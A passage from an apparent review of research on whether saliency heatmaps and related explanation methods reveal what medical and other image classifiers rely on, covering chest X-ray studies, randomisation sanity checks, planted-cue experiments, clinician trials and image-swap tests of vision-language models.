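Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, compared 1,528 Integrated Gradients heatmaps for three classifiers with radiologists' boxes on VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese collection. They used only boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. Even when the predictions were correct, the average share of attribution inside the boxes was at most 15.3%. The low share may be partly due to the method, since Integrated Gradients tends to highlight scattered pixels and the boxes were coarse.

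The team then examined false positives in which the model reported the wrong disease. In these cases the attribution was concentrated on abnormal regions, 9.8% above the level expected by chance. A radiologist checking such a heatmap would see that the model had found a real abnormality, and might accept the wrong diagnosis. Boggust and colleagues would call this a "confuser".

Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into "attentive" ones, where the attribution covered the abnormality, and "blind" ones, where it did not. For one classifier, a transformer called Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart. The result for enlarged hearts is not very surprising, because a heatmap centred on the chest will usually cover the heart.

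They also checked whether the heatmaps changed when they scrambled the networks' learned weights. DenseNet-121 narrowly failed this test, with a correlation of 0.512 between its heatmaps before and after scrambling. Some of what its heatmaps show may therefore come from the X-ray or the network's architecture, regardless of what the network has learned.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could warn of individual errors. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that their networks reported were false positives, depending on the network and hospital. For each one they calculated

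E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

They call this anatomical enrichment (E). If 90% of the attribution lies in a chest region covering 60% of the picture, E is 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the picture has an E of 1. Dividing by the region's area removes the advantage of a large region, but not the advantage of a usual location within the chest.

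They then measured, as an AUC, how well enrichment separated correct reports from false ones. At the NIH, enrichment scored 0.484 for DenseNet-121 and 0.524 for the transformer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple measure of the model's confidence (how far its output was above the threshold for reporting a finding) scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector raised its AUC by no more than 0.011 at any hospital.

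Enrichment was informative in one setting, DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where it scored 0.618. But at the NIH, among equally confident reports, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong. An error detector calibrated at the NIH therefore gave enrichment a negative weight, which made the detector perform worse in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the change between sites came from a different mix of findings, since the relation was near chance for individual findings at both sites.

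In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the most confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of wrong findings from 63.6% to 64.8%.

The arithmetic of Grad-CAM suggests why. In DenseNet-121, the full map before negative values are set to zero satisfies

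Σ M(u, v) = HW × (z − b)

where M(u, v) is the value in the cell at position (u, v), H and W are the grid's height and width, z is the class score, and b is a constant in the network's last layer. The map takes the evidence that already makes up the score and spreads it over the image. A confident false positive has strong evidence behind it, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a real finding. The chest is a generous target, however, so these results alone don't rule out that a tighter marking would work better. Zain and colleagues' false positives make that less likely, since their heatmaps did highlight specific abnormalities.

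Vision-language models can also find the right region and still give the wrong answer. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, the model attended to the correct region in 90.2% of cases from the MS-CXR collection but answered correctly in only 61.2%. It therefore found the right region but gave a wrong answer in at least 29% of cases. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026), which uses liver, brain and breast scans, reports that right and wrong answers can have similar attention maps. The paper distinguishes between where a model gathers information and what it extracts there, and a heatmap shows only the first.

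### How far people agree with each other

All these scores treat one marking, or a consensus of a few, as the correct answer, but radiologists don't always agree even on which findings are present. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of readers' reasoning and visual attention for chest X-rays, compares the findings of several readers with the original report. The readers mentioned 82.5% of the reported cases of fluid around the lungs, but only 37.4% of the cases of pneumonia and 30.0% of the lung lesions. Inexperience doesn't explain these omissions, because senior radiologists agreed with the reports less often (61.4%) than doctors in specialist training after residency (71.2%). When readers disagree about whether a lesion exists, an overlap score depends on whose reading the dataset adopted.

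People don't fully agree about ordinary photographs either. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people a blurred photograph and a question about it, and asked them to sharpen the regions they needed to answer. Three people did this separately for each of 1,374 questions. The researchers ranked the parts of each picture by how much attention they received and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

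The average correlation between different people's maps was 0.62, so a perfect score of 1 would have been an unreasonable target for a model. The attention maps of the question-answering networks of the time correlated with people's maps at about 0.26 at most, well under half the human level. An older program that predicted where people look in a picture, without using the question, scored about 0.50. It probably did well partly because most subjects are near the center of the picture, which a location template would also exploit. The study is ten years old, so its results for those networks can't be used to judge current models, but comparing human, model and question-blind maps is still a good design.

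The meaning of the score also depends on how researchers collect the human evidence. People who sharpen parts of a blurred photograph to answer a question show where they chose to look, while a box drawn afterwards marks what they consider the grounds for their answer. Eye-tracking records everywhere they look, including areas that turn out not to support the answer. For example, a radiologist may look for some time at the top of a lung to rule out a collapse, and then report fluid at the bottom.

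Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, recorded the eye movements of five radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. This "shuffled" measure corrects for places where people look in every image, which deals with much of the template problem. But the researchers analysed the maps without tying them to particular diagnoses, so a network whose maps match a radiologist's gaze overall could still use the wrong region for a given finding.

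People also disagree about text. In HateXplain (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2021), a collection of about 20,000 social media posts, three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. Their agreement on the labels was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An annotator who considers a post normal highlights nothing, so annotators who disagree about whether a post is normal also disagree in their highlights. As with ERASER's datasets, a model's token F1 therefore means little without comparing it to the agreement among the annotators.

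Human disagreement does more than lower the highest score a model can reach. It can reward models for behaving unlike people. Suppose a film review contains three equally long sentences, each of which is enough to show that the reviewer liked the film, and each annotator marks one of them at random. Two annotators mark the same sentence a third of the time, so a model that relies on a single sentence, as they do, gets an average F1 of 0.33 against any one of them. A model that relies on all three always covers the marked sentence, with a precision of ⅓ and a recall of 1, which gives

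F1 = 2 × ⅓ × 1 / (⅓ + 1) = 0.50

The model that uses more text than any annotator scores higher, even though neither model relies on the wrong evidence. Something similar may have happened with consolidation in the CheXlocalize study, where broad heatmaps overlapped with one group's outlines more than another group's outlines did.

Researchers sometimes adjust for disagreement between radiologists by dividing a model's score by the human one. On the 520 Stanford findings, DenseNet-121 would then score 0.575 / 0.888, or 65% of the human level. This helps when comparing tasks, but it doesn't correct for how predictable a finding's location is. An overlap score is most informative for findings whose position varies and on which radiologists agree. Support devices come close to meeting both conditions, so their low hit rate is more troubling than a low score for pneumonia would be.

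Doctors' opinions of a heatmap can also differ from its overlap score. In the IIIT Hyderabad audit, two radiologists assessed heatmaps for 124 cases and rated MedGemma's above MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked regions. The researchers suggest that a radiologist needs to examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader heatmap may be more useful than a tight one. That is a good reason to prefer broader heatmaps for reading images, but it doesn't show that the model used the surrounding area, because the radiologists were judging plausibility.

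A radiologist can still spot suspicious cases by eye. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), which describes a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, one radiologist graded 116 heatmaps from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the disease. The radiologist considered 54.3% acceptable and 26.7% off target, mostly because they highlighted medical hardware. Tubes and wires are plausible shortcuts for this task because doctors attach them to patients they already know are seriously ill. The researchers chose attention weights over Grad-CAM because they believe attention reflects how the model decides, but attention's poor comprehensiveness in ERASER is a reason for caution. The grades alone can't show whether removing the hardware would change the model's output.

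### Whether more accurate models agree more with people

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared gradient-based heatmaps from 84 networks trained on ImageNet with human maps from ClickMe, an online game in which players paint the parts of a photograph that would help someone recognise the object. They scaled the results by how far players agreed with each other. The most accurate networks of the time matched the human maps less well than some weaker ones did. This is the opposite of what we might expect if people use the most reliable evidence and more accurate models learn to use it too.

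One explanation is that the networks gained accuracy from cues that people don't use, which could be shortcuts or the useful but invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Another is that the heatmap method suited the newer networks less well. These included vision transformers, and Chapagai and colleagues' results show that different methods can give quite different pictures of a transformer. A fall in the overlap score across architectures therefore doesn't show whether the networks use different cues or the method works less well.

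More recent medical results don't follow a single trend. Chapagai and colleagues' two networks had nearly the same accuracy but very different hit rates. In the study by Gosai and colleagues, GPT-5 located chest findings better than GPT-4, but both did worse than the smaller specialised network. In a few examples from MedGround-Bench, Xiong and colleagues found that medically trained versions of MedGemma overlapped more with experts' markings than the general Gemma 3 models did. Training on the right subject may matter more than general ability, but these studies can't establish that because they used different tasks and ways of locating the evidence.

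Fel and colleagues also showed that the decline can be avoided without losing accuracy. When they added the players' maps to the training objective, the networks' heatmaps matched people's more closely, and the networks classified ImageNet photographs at least as accurately as before.

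## Experiments with a planted cue

When a heatmap overlaps poorly with an expert's marking, either the model or the attribution method may be at fault, and it is hard to tell which without knowing what the model used. To create a case where this is known, researchers plant a shortcut by adding a cue to the training images of one class, and confirm that the model relies on it. They then test whether an explanation reveals the cue, or whether a person reading the explanation can identify it.

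Confirmation is necessary because a model may ignore a cue in its training data. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues took pictures that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class. They then added the cue and counted how often the answer changed:

score = P(model answers j with the cue added | it did not answer j without it)

where j is the class that carried the cue in training. Suppose a model assigns 200 hand X-rays to other age groups, and adding a hospital tag changes 180 of those answers to "pre-puberty", the class with the tag. The score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as reliant on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. A heatmap that ignores the tag is then wrong about the reliant model, and one that highlights the tag is wrong about the clean model.

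### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

An attribution can't reveal what a network has learned unless it changes when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this change without planting a cue. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, until nothing it had learned remained. They recomputed the heatmap at each stage.

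The simple gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but sets the negative ones to zero on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the output of Guided Backpropagation by a Grad-CAM map. Both produce crisp pictures that look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. A crisp outline of a bird may therefore show only where the bird's edges are and nothing about how the network recognised it.

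Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. But when the ranking included whether each pixel counted for or against the class, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

This happens because, with a black baseline, each attribution is the pixel's brightness multiplied by an average gradient. Suppose a black pixel has brightness 0 and a white one has brightness 1, and their average gradients are 0.8 and 0.5 in the trained network and −0.3 and −0.6 in the random one. The black pixel's attribution is 0 in both networks, while the white pixel's is 0.5 in the trained network and −0.6 in the random one. A heatmap that shows only the size of the attributions has the same dark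 and bright pixels for both networks. The effect is strongest for pictures with a black background, such as the handwritten digits in MNIST. It may also explain some of the similarity that Zain and colleagues found between Integrated Gradients heatmaps before and after they scrambled a chest X-ray network.

The 2018 study also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures, so they had learned no connection between the shape of a digit and its name. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance across most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone judging by eye could also mistake such a network's Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate explanations.

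If a method traces the outline of the main object whatever the network has learned, its heatmaps will overlap with a person's marking even when the network is guessing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the randomization test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Passing is not sufficient, because a useless method that highlighted an arbitrary patch, chosen by a calculation on the network's weights, would also change completely when the weights changed.

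*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that the methods that leave the gradients unmodified all responded to randomization. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation dropped close to zero once the last layer was randomized, which agrees with the 2018 result for signed attributions. So most common methods depend on the model, but it takes a planted cue to test whether that dependence exposes a shortcut.

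### Looking for a cue without knowing what it is

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a trained model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. She has to discover this shortcut, whereas earlier demonstrations had mostly shown that explanations can confirm one that somebody already suspects.

The researchers used three tasks: estimating a child's age group, out of five, from a hand X-ray (12,282 training images), grading arthritis on a five-level scale from a knee X-ray (5,778 training images), and recognising ten dog breeds. They trained a small network and a larger standard one, ResNet-50, with five differently initialised models in each category. They planted three cues, one at a time: a tag with a hospital's initials, two vertical stripes, and a blurred background.

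They tested three kinds of explanation. The attributions were simple gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture. To compare heatmaps they used SSIM, an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. They calculated four scores:

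- **Known cue:** similarity between a reliant model's heatmap for a picture with the cue and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. It should be high.
- **Cause for concern:** similarity between the heatmaps of a reliant and a clean model for pictures without the cue. If it is high, nothing in the heatmap will alert the engineer.
- **False alarm:** similarity between the heatmaps of a clean and a reliant model for pictures with the cue. It should be low.
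- **False alarm against the ideal:** similarity between a clean model's heatmap and the ideal one that highlights only the cue. It should also be low.

The results for hand X-rays were:

| Score | Cue | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known cue | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
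| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm against the ideal | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the picture contained it and the model relied on it. None reliably highlighted the blur, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was. The known-cue score for the blur was at most 0.35 on all three tasks.

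The false alarms are more worrying because they also occur with the visible cue. For the dog photographs, simple gradients scored 0.71 against the ideal map when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. Someone who saw either heatmap would have concluded that the model used the tag.

Guided Backpropagation ranked first at finding the known tag, although it had failed the randomization test four years earlier. It probably did well because printed letters have sharp edges, which the method highlights regardless of what the model uses. It also had the highest false-alarm scores for the tag, so testing only models that relied on the tag would have led researchers to choose the worst method.

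The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the heatmaps don't indicate an unknown cue, but 0.35 to 0.39 is only weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. So, except with Guided Backpropagation, the reliant and clean models produced different-looking heatmaps for pictures without the tag. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the heatmaps of two clean models differ. Even a real difference might not help the engineer, since she has only one model and the tag isn't in the picture in front of her.

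The second kind of explanation was TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced to test a model's dependence on a concept instead of on pixels. The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and some random ones. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups using the numbers that the pictures produce in one of the network's layers. This gives a direction v, pointing from "no stripes" to "stripes". For each picture x of a class, the software calculates

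S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's output and h turns that output into the class score. S is positive if a small step towards "stripes" would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive, so 80 out of 100 zebras would give 0.80. Because any random set of pictures also produces some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure many times and keep only concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5.

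In the 2022 study, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. It was also less prone to false alarms than the attributions. But when they tested only concepts that a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the reliant and clean models gave statistically indistinguishable results. An automatic version cuts pictures into segments and treats these as candidate concepts, so that the user doesn't have to guess which ones to test. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples the researchers tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

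The third kind ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction, which is how much the model's error on a test picture would change if a given training picture had more weight in training. If a tagged X-ray brings up a list of tagged training X-rays, the user may notice the pattern. But a user who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to start from a tagged X-ray. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the correct class. That share rose when the model relied on the cue, so the check would have reassured the user about the defective model.

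Adebayo and colleagues then gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant cues and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
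|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the reliant model. TCAV names the concept it tests, which may be easier to act on than a bright patch in a heatmap. Explanations were still of some use without a warning, since the reliant model's median rating was 3 with any of them and 4 with none. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training pictures also gave the clean model a 3.

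To confirm that a model relies on a suspected visible cue, an analyst should compute the attribution on pictures that contain the cue, for the class the cue is supposed to indicate. Given the false alarms, I would also compute the same heatmap for a model known to ignore the cue, as a control.

### A trained classifier instead of a human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a reliant or a clean model. The classifier's accuracy on explanations from new models is the explainer divergence score. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it always told the two apart.

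The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average error in bits is approximately

loss ≈ 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of reliant and clean models. D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never coincide. Real classifiers seldom come close enough to the optimum for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

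The experiments used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole picture. For each cue, there were 100 reliant and 100 clean models, with 70 of each used to train the classifier and 30 kept for the test. Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
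|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost perfectly identify models that relied on the cue from heatmaps of pictures without the cue and outside the cue's class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would show a person that a model relied on the cue.

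They also found that the 2022 similarity scores barely separated a perfect heatmap method, which always highlights whatever the model uses, from a useless one that outputs random noise. The known-cue score was 1.000 for the perfect method and 0.965 for the useless one, and the cause-for-concern score was 0.991 and 0.996. The explainer divergence score separated them clearly, at 0.82 for the perfect method and 0.51 for the useless one. Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between unrelated pictures, so the weakness may be worse for simple shapes than for X-rays, but it still makes their moderate scores harder to trust.

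The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because "unknown cue" means something different in each. In the 2022 user study, people had to notice a problem without having seen the cue at work. Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier on explanations from 140 models, labelled by whether each model relied on the cue, and then used it to look for the same cue in new models. The classifier had no information about what the cue looked like in the picture, but its training included many examples of the cue's effects. An engineer with one arthritis model has no such training set. A stronger test would train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes and evaluate it on models that rely on noise.

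It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Training on altered pictures may change a network's heatmaps everywhere, for instance by making them rougher, and a classifier could learn to recognise that side effect. That would be enough to screen models, but not to identify the shortcut.

Pooling many explanations may work better for discovery, because it can reveal a pattern that a reader would miss in a handful. The search for recurring concepts in audio classifiers and the dermatologist's session with Shared Interest both pooled explanations.

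### People reading heatmaps

Kim and colleagues had already tested human readers with captioned pictures in their 2017 paper. They wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the data the caption always matched the picture, and in others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They trained a network on each version and then removed the captions. The network would lose accuracy only if it had relied on them.

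The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, even when the caption was always right. For cucumbers, some relied more on the picture and others more on the caption. A model may therefore not use a cue even if it is perfectly predictive. An experimenter who skipped this check could have wrongly concluded that the heatmap had missed the caption, when the network did not use it.

Kim and colleagues then showed heatmaps to 50 people recruited online. Each person completed six tasks, covering the three classes and two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task they saw four pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the model. They identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error is about six percentage points if we treat the 300 judgements as independent,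 so this is no evidence that the heatmaps helped.

People who answered incorrectly were very confident roughly as often as people who answered correctly. Whenever one attribution method led people to the correct answer, the other did not, so a second heatmap would have conflicted with the first, with no way to tell which was right.

TCAV's scores closely matched what the networks had used, but Kim and colleagues compared those scores with people's impressions of heatmaps, which is an uneven comparison. They did not show the same people TCAV results, and a number computed from the heatmap, such as the share of attribution on the caption, might have done better than people's impressions. The participants were also not experts, and a caption is an unusual cue. The 2022 user study partly addresses these limits because its participants did see TCAV results, but even they rejected the model only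 after a warning.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomized study of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw model predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps over chest X-rays.

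Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients without help, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The accuracies below are the baseline of 73.0% plus or minus the reported changes.

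| Help from the model | Accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt performance far more than the standard model helped it, and the heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the loss. That 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore can't rule out a sizeable benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left more than a third of the loss.

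In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Training might help with that. The task also differed from an audit. The clinicians were trying to diagnose patients, and each saw the biased model on only three cases, so they had little chance to notice that it went wrong with one kind of patient. The result is better evidence about heatmaps as a bedside safeguard than about their use by a developer who has a week to examine a thousand of them.

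Heatmaps may add little even when nobody has biased the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The conditions came in that order, so some of the improvement could also come from seeing the scans a second and third time.

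### How the display changes the judgement

Whether a heatmap seems to match an object depends partly on how it is displayed. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, computed Grad-CAM maps for ImageNet photographs and displayed them as masks that show only the regions above a threshold, as contour lines, or as continuous heatmaps. They assigned 30 people to each display. In each of 60 trials, a person saw nine versions of the same map with different settings, such as the threshold, and selected those that faithfully captured the object.

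They used Boggust and colleagues' coverage measures to sort the maps. A map "overestimates" the object if it covers at least three-quarters of the object but at most a quarter of the map lies on it. A map "underestimates" the object if it covers at most a quarter of the object but at least three-quarters of the map lies on it. People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map overestimated the object and 2.41 when it underestimated it. They accepted more versions when the display showed different levels of importance. For overestimating maps, they accepted 4.24 versions with contours and 3.90 with heatmaps, but 2.63 with masks.

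This leniency is a problem for anyone trying to detect shortcuts. A map that covers both a lesion and the pen mark beside it overestimates the lesion, and it should make a reader suspicious. People were harder on maps that cover only part of the lesion, though these are more likely to come from a model with a good but incomplete reason.

The display also changed how strongly people responded to better overlap. In Zhao and colleagues' statistical model, when IoU rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. Two teams could therefore show the same attribution to similar people and report different levels of agreement if they displayed it differently. However, Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous maps, and most of their participants had little background in AI. They also asked only whether the map matched the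 object, so the study measures plausibility, not whether people could tell what the model used.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Planted cues provide something that case reports can't, which is a success rate. An analyst can put such a rate into the Bayesian calculation used earlier, where 30% of comparable models rely on a shortcut. Suppose a reader of explanations is right with probability a, whether the model uses a shortcut or not. After the reader reports a shortcut, its probability is

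P = 0.30a / (0.30a + 0.70(1 − a))

| Reader | Accuracy (a) | Probability of a shortcut after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| People judging heatmaps in the caption experiment | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Trained classifier, heatmaps of dSprites, noise cue | 0.717 | 0.52 |
| Trained classifier, heatmaps of 3dshapes, noise cue | 0.987 | 0.97 |

The last two rows use the same attribution method and kind of cue, and differ only in the pictures. Because the rate changes that much between two sets of simple shapes, it can't be assumed to hold for skin lesions.

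Natural shortcuts are probably harder to find than planted ones. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues kept models that changed their answer more than 85% of the time when the cue appeared, and discarded those that did so between 10% and 85% of the time. A model in a hospital may well fall in that discarded range, relying on a scanner's signature for some patients and on the disease for others. Natural cues also come in groups, so a clinic's camera, rulers and lighting may all point to the same label. Finally, experimenters can only plant cues that they can add to a picture, which excludes biological cues like the one the Warwick team found, such as a tumour's grade.

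Other differences make natural shortcuts easier to find. A dermatologist knows why a ruler is in a photograph and can guess why it might go with a diagnosis, but couldn't make a similar guess about an arbitrary stripe. Natural shortcuts also leave evidence outside the heatmap, such as a drop in accuracy at another hospital or a column in the dataset's records. Participants in these experiments had no such evidence.

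Which of these considerations matters more probably depends on the cue. A developer who suspects that her model relies on pen marks can plant them in her own photographs, train copies of the model that rely on the marks and copies that don't, and measure how often her heatmaps distinguish the two. This would give her a usable rate for pen marks, but not for a cue she hasn't thought of.

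## Changing the input to see what the answer depends on

Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected from heatmaps that their horse classifier relied on a source tag, and confirmed this by cutting the tag out of the pictures. Such a test is called an intervention, a deliberate change to the input to see whether the output changes. It is more direct than a heatmap, which estimates what mattered. If an analyst removes a pen mark from a photograph, changes nothing else and gets a different answer, then the answer depended on the mark, even if the heatmap doesn't highlight it.

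However, an intervention tests only the change the analyst chose to make. A heatmap scores every pixel, but removing the pen mark doesn't show whether the model also relies on the ruler beside it. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored what was removed, because it may have had other evidence for the same conclusion.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five were vision-language models: three general ones (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B) and two medical ones (MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B). Two language models, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received the questions without any image, so their scores show how well a system can do from the wording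 alone. The last system, a vision-only reference, used the image but not the wording. It applies a simple classifier for each finding to features extracted by an image network called RAD-DINO.

In 1,852 of the questions, the systems had to decide whether a finding such as pneumonia was present. In the other 696, they had to decide whether a sentence from a radiology report described the X-ray accurately. The vision-only reference did not answer those 696.

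For the questions about findings, the researchers swapped in another patient's X-ray and asked the same question again. In one version the new patient had the same label for that finding, and in the other the opposite label. They calculated three percentages, using only the questions that a system had originally answered correctly:

- **Opposite-label flip rate (OFR):** the share of answers that change when the new X-ray has the opposite label. It should be high.
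- **Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR):** the share of answers that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label. It should also be high.
- **Swap specificity premium (SSP):** OFR − (100 − UAR)

Suppose a system changes 60 of 100 correct answers when the label changes and 20 when only the patient changes. The premium is 60 − 20 = 40. Subtracting the 20 removes the changes that any new picture would cause. A system that gives the same answer regardless of the picture has a premium of zero.

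Gemma, Qwen, MedGemma-1.5-4B and the vision-only reference all used the image. They changed between 48.4% and 59.5% of their correct answers under the opposite-label swap, so even they kept about half when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. Their premiums ranged from 22.7 to 41.8. Mistral changed only 15.0%, and its premium of 1.4 was not clearly above zero. LLaVA-Med received the images but answered "Yes" whatever they showed. The researchers ran a converted copy of LLaVA-Med that they had not checked against the original, so the conversion may have caused this. When they repeated the swaps on X-rays from Stanford, every system fell into the same category.

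On ordinary accuracy, however, MedGemma-27B-text outscored Mistral and LLaVA-Med without ever receiving an image. It answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, mainly by answering "Yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. On one block of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points higher than Gemma, the most accurate system overall. On 1,400 questions that mixed present and absent findings, it scored 46.4%, while answering "No" every time would have scored 53.6%. The 55.3% also excludes 251 questions that it declined to answer without the image. If those count as wrong, its overall accuracy falls to 49.8%.

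The fairest comparison is balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the X-ray, where always giving the same answer scores 50%. The text-only model scored 53.0%, MedGemma-1.5-4B 57.4%, Qwen 61.0% and Gemma 63.4%. The vision-only reference scored 66.0% on the 1,400 of these questions that it could answer. The image therefore helped the models that used it, but not by much.

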